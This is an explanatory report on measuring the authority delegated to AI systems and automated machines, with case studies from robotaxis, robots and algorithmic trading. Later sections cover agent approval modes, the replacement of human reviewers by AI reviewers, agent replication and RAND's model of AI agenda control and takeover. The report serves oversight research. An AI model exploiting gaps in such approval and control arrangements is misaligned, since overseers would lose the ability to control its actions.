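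Remote staff helped Waymo cars that had stopped in California 161,824 times during the quarter, or about once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The cars therefore still need people regularly, but this help comes after a car has stopped, unlike supervision that could prevent a crash. The number of cars each remote worker handles would better indicate how closely staff can watch the cars between stops.

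### Driver assistance

Many more cars have driver-assistance systems, which control steering and speed while the driver watches the road. The main US federal source of data on them is a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It requires companies to report certain crashes, but not how many cars have these systems or how far people drive with them switched on, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone.

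The order covers crashes in which the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it (NHTSA, 2021). Without the 30-second window, the data could miss crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. But NHTSA says companies have sometimes reported driverless systems as driver assistance, and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct the records. These errors make it unclear whether a person was supposed to be in charge of the vehicle.

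A driver who is present may also fail to intervene in time. NHTSA is investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software that people add to their own cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Under the counting rule, these cars would count as supervised because their drivers were responsible for watching the road. A measure of autonomy would also need to record how often people catch the system's mistakes, as with approval prompts in Claude Code.

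### Factory robots and humanoids

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation separately counts professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 of these in 2025.

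The federation has also begun to count humanoid robots. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that manufacturers sold about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use. To qualify, a robot must look human-like and operate autonomously in a place designed for people, though it needn't have legs. The number at work was well below 7,000, because many buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

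Shipments of humanoid robots have probably risen since 2025. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at three times the federation's figure for all of 2025. Some of the gap may arise because the federation excludes consumer and military humanoids. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026.

### What each figure counts

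| Equipment | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | About 4,000 Waymo cars | Machines under learned control |
| Robotaxi driving | About 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo only | Unsupervised distance, which an assumed speed converts to hours |
| Remote assistance | 161,824 stops in California in one quarter | Times that staff helped a car |
| Driver assistance | No total for cars or miles from the crash order | Crashes |
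| Industrial robots | 5 million | Machines, whatever controls them |
| Humanoid robots | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Machines sold, whether or not they do productive work |
| Process and building control | Apparently none | Nothing yet |

The largest count of machines in the table, from the International Federation of Robotics (2026), is the least informative about AI. It uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This definition does not require AI, so it includes an arm that has repeated the same movements since 1995.

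In its *top 5 global robotics trends 2026*, the federation writes that robots using AI to work independently are becoming more common, but its totals don't count them separately. Even a count of robots with AI could be too broad, because the federation's examples include software that predicts failures. A model that warns of a worn bearing doesn't control the arm's movements the way a model that decides where to grip each part does.

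A combined count of robots and robotaxis would hide most changes in AI authority. The 16,000 cars Waymo plans to add would raise the count by about 0.3 per cent, and it wouldn't change if factories put 16,000 existing arms under the control of learned models.

### Agents connected to control systems

Robot counts can also miss AI control completely. Suppose a data centre connects an agent to the software that runs its cooling plant. The agent calls a tool named `set_water_temperature`, the control software checks that the value is within its limits, and a valve opens. A learned model now controls the cooling for the whole building, although the company has bought no robot, registered no vehicle and may be using 15-year-old pumps and valves.

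An agent's authority over equipment depends heavily on the limits in the control software. If the software rejects any temperature outside a safe range, the agent has much less authority than an operator who can change the range. An inventory would need to record both the agent's connection to the equipment and these limits, and companies seldom publish either.

The AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* offers some early evidence from published agent tools. Its "physical extensions" category covers robotic arms, laboratory tools and robots in open environments. The paper also lists drone navigation among the high-stakes tools that already exist, although it found relatively few official high-stakes servers outside finance. It groups industrial tasks with logistics, healthcare, public safety and several other areas, and the whole group accounts for 5 per cent of the tools and 1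 per cent of server downloads.

These figures are a lower bound because factory operators have little reason to publish the code that connects an agent to their machines. If an agent operates a cooling plant through a web page, the count may include only its browser tool.

The publication of a drone tool doesn't show that anyone has flown a drone with it. A regulator couldn't examine all 177,436 tools in the study by hand, but could examine the small number of drone and laboratory tools. For each one, the regulator could find out which equipment the tool works with and whether it limits height, speed or temperature, and ask the developer about its users.

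### What the driverless-car reports revealed

Companies that run driverless cars in California report to the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA. Most other equipment has no comparable reporting system. A manufacturer that starts using a learned model to control a factory arm generally doesn't have to report the change, and neither does a landlord who connects an agent to a building's heating. Workplace accident reports record injuries, but usually not whether a learned model chose the movement that caused them. Automated trading is one of the few other activities with its own reporting rules.

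Disengagement counts, the best-known figures on driverless cars, are among the least useful. From 2014, California required companies testing such cars to report disengagements, in which a test driver took over because of a technical failure or a safety concern. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt would report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars were safer.

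The reports also left out cars in commercial service. The last set covered about 9 million test miles over a year, less than a third of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026.

California's new rules replace disengagements with events that depend less on a test driver's judgement. Companies must report total miles, system failures and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During testing, they must also report hard braking. The rules define this as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more.

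Crash reports have helped investigators find specific faults. After a Pony.ai crash, NHTSA found a rounding error in the code, and the company corrected it in the three affected cars. The California State Assembly cites research that found 58 per cent of driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In 2023, NHTSA investigated complaints that Cruise cars braked too hard and caused such collisions. It closed the case after Cruise recalled its software.

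Anyone can calculate a collision rate when companies also report mileage. Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, or from about 10 per million miles to about 6. The CPUC counts any contact, however minor, so serious crashes may not have fallen as fast. Companies reported 927 crashes nationwide to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, but without mileage, a rise in that total could simply mean that more cars were on the road.

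Regulators learned much less about problems they hadn't asked about. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* includes the number of passengers on each trip and the requests for wheelchair-accessible rides that operators couldn't meet. But in a decision on its reporting rules, the CPUC noted that its programmes didn't require detailed information about cars that stopped when they should have been moving. The DMV knew of such cases only from social media and the news. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road.

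Companies must now report how long each immobilised self-driving car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. The last detail matters for any machines that run the same model, because one fault could stop them all. In July 2026, NHTSA's head described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the federal government was working on rules for how these cars behave on the road.

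Measuring AI control of vehicles depends on companies telling the truth. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked them into its path. The California DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. These restrictions correspond closely to access and autonomy, so California's permits may become one of the clearest public records of how much authority an AI system has.

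The operator of a cooling plant could report how many hours an AI model controlled it, the range of settings the model could choose, and how often an engineer or an automatic limit overrode the model. The hours would be essential for interpreting the number of overrides, because ten in a day would be far more worrying than ten in a year.

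## Algorithmic trading as a precedent

Trading firms let programs place orders long before anyone gave a language model access to email. Financial regulators have since had to work out how to count those programs, limit them and switch them off. Their records also include almost second-by-second reconstructions of two failures.

### What trading firms delegated

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. If it offered them all at once, the price would drop before most of them had sold. Brokers used to avoid this by selling in small lots through the day, and execution algorithms now do the same. The fund decides what to sell and how much, and the algorithm chooses the time, size and price of each order. It should stop once it has sold the million shares.

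In high-frequency trading, the program also decides whether to trade. It might buy a share and sell it within a second. People design the strategy and set its limits, but they don't choose individual trades. The program also has no natural stopping point.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". According to the *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, this excludes programs that only alert traders to opportunities or only route orders. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that uses connections built for speed, involves no person in individual orders and sends an average of at least two messages a second in one security, or four a second across a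 whole trading venue.

### How much trading the programs do

Estimates from before that definition took effect depended heavily on the method. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. It first counted all trading by firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. It then counted any firm that changed or cancelled its orders in a stock very quickly.

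| What is counted | Specialist firms only | Any firm with very short-lived orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Trades | 30% | 49% |
| Orders | 58% | 76% |

The columns differ mostly because the narrower method leaves out banks' high-frequency trading desks. The shares rise down each column because high-frequency traders cancel many of the orders they place. A report could accurately put their share of this market at a quarter or three-quarters, depending on the method and measure it used.

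ESMA collected figures from 52 trading venues for 2018 and 2019 and found that high-frequency trading made up around 60 per cent of share trading. The proportion was stable over the two years. It was much higher than in 2013, but the difference may reflect the later figure's use of the legal definition and a different sample. In bonds, algorithmic trading rose from almost nothing to about 80 per cent of volume within a few months in 2019. A jump that sudden could reflect a change at one or two large venues as easily as a change in how most people trade bonds.

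The US futures data are better for measuring growth because they were collected using one method throughout. CME, the largest US futures exchange, has traders mark electronic orders as manual or automated. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), a study for the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), uses CME's records to compare two two-year periods.

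| Futures on | Automated share of volume, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agricultural products | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Automation grew fastest where people had still been doing much of the trading. Haynes and Roberts's figures include slow execution algorithms as well as high-frequency trading, a distinction that other sources blur. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* attributes roughly 80 per cent of currency futures volume and two-thirds of interest rate futures volume to high-frequency traders. These percentages probably describe all automated trading, because they are so close to Haynes and Roberts's. They also cover only futures, whereas most currency trading takes place directly between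 banks and their clients.

By 2026 the share had become less interesting because nearly everyone used algorithms. ESMA now regards professional trading without them as the exception, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary of new guidance by the law firm CMS.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash centres on an execution algorithm. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account, a report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began using the algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard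 to price or time".

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000 a minute, the program would aim to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived.

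High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could place and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

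Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price.

The fund company had limited its program's total sales and its rate of selling relative to volume, but had set no minimum price. The exchange's trading pause did what a price limit in the program might have done earlier.

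Researchers still dispute whether the sale caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading as prices fell. High-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell, so they could not have absorbed the sale for long. Other researchers they cite point to a breakdown in the usual link between futures and share prices, or to warning signs in the order flow hours before the crash. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded more broadly that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. A yearly average of those measures would mostly reflect the improvement in normal conditions.

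### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
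| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg to stop once an order was filled, and doesn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Staff install new code in stages, and a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, about 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system begins sending staff emails that mention "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and customers' orders on the eighth server set off the old code |

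The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares the customers had already bought or sold. SMARS sent millions of orders from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

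While the system was still trading, Knight's staff looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unintended long positions and $3.15 billion in unintended short positions. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted.

Almost any of several missing limits would have reduced the loss:

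- Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it.
- Knight had no cap on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block further orders.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but going over it didn't stop anything.
- The main monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm.
- Staff had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system.

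Knight capped order prices at 9.5 per cent from the best price in the market, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

Like OWASP's leftover plugins, Power Peg would have appeared in an inventory of everything SMARS could run, but not in a log of recent activity before that morning.

### The controls, and what they count

Knight's failure violated the market access rule (15c3-5), which the SEC had already adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, including when customers trade under a broker's identity. Brokers must have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm. They must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

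Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012 that mistakenly said Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. In its reviews, Knight had largely confirmed that existing controls worked and hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). A legal duty to have limits evidently doesn't ensure that they work, so a regulator that measured safety by counting certificates would have classed Knight as safe.

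European rules go further in identifying the programs. A firm must notify its national regulator, and the regulator of each venue where it trades, that it uses algorithms. Each order must carry a code for the algorithm that generated it. Reports of completed trades separately identify the person or algorithm that decided to trade and the one that carried it out. A regulator can therefore tell whether a program decided to sell or only chose how to carry out the sale, a distinction that few logs of AI agents' actions record.

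Firms must also test their algorithms and retest them after any change that may alter their behaviour. According to CMS, stress tests must show that systems can handle twice the messages or trades of the previous six months. Firms must set price limits and cap the size of orders and the number of messages. They also need a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on. Such a throttle would have been well suited to stopping Power Peg. A kill switch lets the firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

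| Control | What a regulator can count with it |
|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers' limits, by examining their records |
| EU notifications | Firms that use algorithms, and the venues where they do so |
| Algorithm codes on orders | Orders and trades by each program |
| Audit trails | Every order, change, cancellation and trade, in sequence |
| Order limits | Orders blocked, if firms keep statistics |
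| Kill switches | Emergency shutdowns, if firms report them |
| Trading halts | How often a market itself had to stop |

ESMA found 246 notifications to firms' home regulators and 911 to the regulators of trading venues across 18 countries, so the average firm used algorithms on about four venues. These counts don't measure how much any firm traded, and they would not change if a firm doubled its algorithms' order limits.

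The EU system also doesn't fully track the trading access that firms pass on to others. Some brokers let clients send orders directly to an exchange using the broker's trading code, and some of those clients let their own clients do the same. National regulators received 87 notifications from firms based in their countries that provide such access, but EU law doesn't require these firms to report how many clients have it or whether those clients can pass it on. Websites face a similar problem when one well-known agent service visits on behalf of thousands of people.

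Audit trails are the most complete of these records. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders in US shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation. US exchanges also introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee had concluded that CME's five-second pause worked well on 6 May but could be too short if major news broke.

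### Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to create something closer to the European register. Regulation AT, which it proposed in 2015, would have required more firms that traded automatically through direct connections to register with the agency. They would also have had to set limits on orders, test their programs and keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena.

The demand for source code drew the strongest objections. Trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret and didn't trust the government to protect it from theft. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected that firms would lose the legal protection a subpoena gives them. Others argued that the rule was too detailed, would burden smaller firms and would duplicate controls that exchanges and brokers already had. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require a vote of its commissioners before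 staff could demand code, and to limit registration to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. But in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three broad principles, which leave exchanges to write the detailed rules.

Access to source code would have helped little in measuring a trading system's authority. Knight's code explains why the orders kept coming, but the size of the loss depended on the limits around the code. Inspecting the program would help even less with AI models, because a model's billions of numerical parameters reveal far less about what it will do than ordinary code does. The registration requirement was more useful for measurement, but the dispute over source code helped defeat it.

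### Trading volume and national output

In the US national accounts, the whole industry that deals in securities, commodity contracts and investments produces roughly 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. The industry includes fund managers and financial advisers as well as trading firms. Yet algorithms do most of the trading that sets the prices of companies together worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Part of the contrast between the two percentages comes from their different bases, not from software. GDP includes what traders and brokers earn for their services but not the value of the shares traded, so human traders also controlled sums far larger than their industry's output.

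Change over time is better evidence. Between Haynes and Roberts's two periods, the share of metals futures trading done by programs rose by 13.5 percentage points. If the commission is the same, a broker adds the same amount to GDP whether a person or a program placed the order. If automation lowers commissions, measured output could even fall as programs do more of the trading. Authority in this industry therefore moved from people to software without a matching change in economic size. Regulators could see the shift because the order records had a field showing whether a person or a program placed each order.

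### How far the comparison holds

Trading is unusually easy to measure. Every order on an exchange passes through one system, which can record it, reject it or stop the market. An order also has only a few parts, such as the security, quantity and price, so a computer can check it against a limit in well under a second. When an AI agent reads a contract, emails a supplier and deletes a file, no single system observes all three actions. There is also no obvious limit for email equivalent to a maximum order value. Payment networks are the closest equivalent to an exchange for agents, but they cover only purchases.

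Another difference is that exchanges can cancel some trades after they happen. They could cancel the most extreme trades of the flash crash because both sides had traded through them under rules that allowed it. If an agent sends a confidential document to a competitor, no one can reverse that disclosure in the same way. Even in trading, cancellation is a limited remedy, as Knight's loss shows.

Many trades also take place away from exchanges, and the EU's rules on algorithms mainly cover trading on venues. In 2021 ESMA saw merit in extending some of the rules to firms that trade directly with their clients, but most of the banks and brokers that replied strongly disagreed, arguing that such a firm's faulty quotes endangered only the firm itself. In US government debt, CME could see most trading in both the bonds and the futures on them, but no regulator could, according to The DESK's *SEC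 report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. If regulators struggle to combine records from two closely related markets, combining records of agents' email, code and payments will be much harder.

Placing limits outside the program is probably the trading practice that carries over best to AI agents. Knight's orders were each valid, but their total was absurd. Similarly, an agent that sends one refund may be doing its job, but one that sends 4,000 in an hour almost certainly isn't. A company can block the excess with an hourly limit, without understanding the model.

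### AI agents that trade

EU regulators have so far fitted AI into the existing rules. On 26 February 2026, ESMA (2026) published non-binding guidance for national regulators that includes a section on AI. According to CMS, firms should explain in their yearly self-assessments how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and the algorithms should be explainable, which may be difficult for many AI tools. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently list trading as a high-risk use, though the list is open to review every year.

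The guidance treats a trading strategy as decision logic with a defined objective, which a firm can test and distinguish from its other strategies. This definition suits a program that splits up large orders. The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders* reports that ESMA considers this stage of trading the most promising use of AI. The definition suits a general agent much less well. An agent told to invest $50,000 sensibly may follow one strategy on Monday and another on Tuesday, and an update to its underlying model could change both. Under the testing rules, a firm would arguably have to treat each such update as a material change.

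The US market access rule doesn't mention AI, but its limits apply to the orders a broker sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI agent produced them. Counting agents is harder than limiting their orders. EU law doesn't require a private investor who lets an agent use an ordinary brokerage app to notify a regulator, because the investor isn't an investment firm, and a broker that merely routes the order isn't engaged in algorithmic trading. The trade would appear in the records as an ordinary customer order, with nothing to show that software had made the decision.

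## Combining the indicators into one score

Spending limits are measured in dollars, tool use in downloads and robotaxi driving in miles. To tell whether AI agents overall hold more authority than they did a year ago, someone would have to put figures like these on a common scale and decide how much each one matters. Combining them would produce a single score, called a composite index.

### How to build a composite index

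The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, divides building a composite score into ten steps. Six of them cause most of the difficulty in scoring an AI agent's authority.

Builders of a composite score start by defining what they want to measure, which here would be delegated authority rather than capability. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as an innovation index would if it added research spending to the number of new products. An authority index would have the same fault if it added agents' permissions to the number of actions they take.

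The builders then choose indicators. When direct data are missing they can use a proxy, as Merlin Stein did with downloads of agent tools. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends data coverage of at least 65 per cent for each indicator, but Stein had download data for only 20 per cent of servers. Statisticians can fill gaps with estimates, though most methods assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on how large it is. This assumption fails for incomes if high earners are less likely to report them. Companies that give agents the most access may likewise be the least willing to publish how much they give.

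The next step is to rescale each indicator. A common method, min-max, turns each value x into (x − min) / (max − min), so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the agents in a survey can reach between 2 and 18 company systems. An agent that can reach 10 systems gets a score of (10 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 0.5. If the survey adds an agent that can reach 162 systems, the first agent's score falls to 8 / 160 = 0.05, although its access hasn't changed. Builders can avoid this by keeping the minimum and maximum from a base year, but later scores can then go above 1.

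The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. An index with three payment indicators and one email indicator, all weighted equally, gives payments three times the weight of email. Gross domestic product has a better basis for its weights because it values goods and services at their prices, whereas permission to delete a customer's records has no market price.

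Finally, builders combine the weighted indicators, usually by averaging them. They then repeat the calculation with other indicators, ranges, weights and types of average to test how sensitive the result is to these choices. If the score rises under some reasonable choices and falls under others, the index can't show whether authority rose or fell.

### Scales for a single agent

Several proposals score one agent at a time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels based on the role left to the user.

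| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

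Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's capability, but their proposed test mixes the two. An evaluator has the agent try a set of tasks alone, gradually adds help until it succeeds often enough, and bases its autonomy level on the help it needed. An incompetent agent that never asks permission could therefore get a low level, even if nobody supervises it in practice. The "user" can also be another AI, so an agent could be at level 4 with no person approving anything.

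*Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, rates capability and permission separately, with five levels for each. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of level 4, but ExxonMobil allows it only level 3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Another system helps engineers interpret oil-field reports. It is capable of level 3 but may only give advice, which is level 2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

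Levels like these rank agents but don't measure how far apart they are. A company's average could be 3 because all its agents work under supervision, or because half do nothing unasked and nobody watches the other half. One agent can also have more freedom for some actions than for others. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) describe a fictional banking assistant in *AI-GRACE* that can look up account information freely but needs the client's approval for every payment. They rate an agent's independence on a scale from 0 to 4, which they say is not a measure of risk. The agent's actual limits are set out in a separate record of its permitted accounts, tools and actions.

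Companies can also score agents for risk, but these scores often measure more than authority. The Agency-Risk Index in *MI9* (2025) counts planning ability as well as the right to act without approval, so a better model could raise an agent's score even if its permissions stayed the same. The ProofAgent Index in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) rates whether an agent is ready for production, so an agent with vast authority could score well if its controls were good.

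Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, come closer to scoring authority. They rate the greatest harm an agent could cause from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, then add a severity-weighted score for its tools. Unlike Stein's tool counts, this tool score has a cap, so that an agent can't move into a higher risk tier just by having many tools.

### Indexes of corporate power and adoption

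*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a society-wide index of how much power companies and other groups have to shape AI. The index would combine the bases of that power, the means of using it, its scope and its degree. The paper recommends that experts choose the exact indicators. Such an index could show that a few AI companies were gaining influence over everyone else, but it would not measure the authority agents have, such as how many customer records they can delete.

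*Counting AI*, from the US think tank Brookings, proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index to measure adoption. AI companies already meter how many tokens, or fragments of text, their models process. Brookings suggests converting this and other usage into a common unit and publishing totals by industry and region. The data would be timely and require no new surveys of the firms that use AI. But an agent that summarised a 500-page report would add far more to the index than one that approved a million-dollar payment in ten words.

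### Adding an AI to a committee

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, proposes measuring who can make decisions. Its model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

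Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla form a committee that decides by majority. Any two of them can settle a vote, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions: Ana and Ben, Ana and Carla, and Ben and Carla. All three together are decisive but not minimal, because any one of them could leave and the other two would still win.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions without the AI |
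|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana, Ben, Carla and an AI | 3 of 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana, Ben and an AI | 2 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the committee gives an AI a vote, a majority becomes three votes out of four. The AI has no more power than Ana, Ben or Carla, since each of the four belongs to three of the four possible three-member coalitions. But the people can decide without the AI only if all three agree. If the AI replaces Carla instead, Ana and Ben can decide without it only if they both agree.

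Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. These measures would miss an AI that doesn't vote but writes the shortlist. The coalitions would still contain only people, even though no option the AI left out could win. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and list it as a separate way for people to lose power, alongside people losing votes and AIs gaining them.

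Moon and Boudreaux also describe a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator or a committee that requires unanimity also fits that description, so an observer has to look at who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

Identifying every decisive coalition in a government or large company would be hard. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, suggests trends that are easier to record: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. The researchers are also developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

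### A direct measure of agents' authority

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to software and appears to be the most direct published measure of the authority that agents hold. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and identifies the minimal groups of participants that can bring about each one. A participant can be a person, an agent or an AI reviewer.

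Chen and colleagues tested 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The table shows six of them.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Average participants needed | Outcomes that need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.47 | 279 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.86 | 473 |
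| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.99 | 7 |

Switching Codex to Full Access adds only two outcomes, so a list of what it can do would barely change. The main effect is that Codex can bring about every outcome alone, up from 53 per cent.

The average number of participants can also be misleading. Codex's first two configurations have the same average, although a person gives the second approval in one and an AI gives it in the other. Yolo with Model Review has a higher average than Gemini's default, although it requires a person for only seven outcomes, compared with 473 for Gemini's default. An index that treated a higher average as better oversight would rank Yolo with Model Review above Gemini's default, which is the wrong order for anyone concerned about human control.

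Chen and colleagues also score each participant. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex has to ask for approval, the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.76. The user scores 0.23.

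If the agent starts a second agent with the same rights, which Chen and colleagues call replication, both score 0.76 because neither needs the other. If the second agent is instead a reviewer whose consent the first agent needs, the first agent's score falls. A simple count of agents would rise by one in both cases.

The 599 outcomes all count equally, so the scores still depend on which outcomes the researchers listed. The tests measure what each configuration allows, but not how many people use it or what their agents can reach. Nobody appears to have published an index that adds up agents' authority across real deployments.

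### Two deployments, two rankings

Suppose someone used such an index to score two deployments from 0 to 1. Deployment A has administrator rights on a company's servers, but a person approves nearly every step. Deployment B handles customer service with moderate access, and a person occasionally approves a step.

| Deployment | Access | Privileges | Autonomy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
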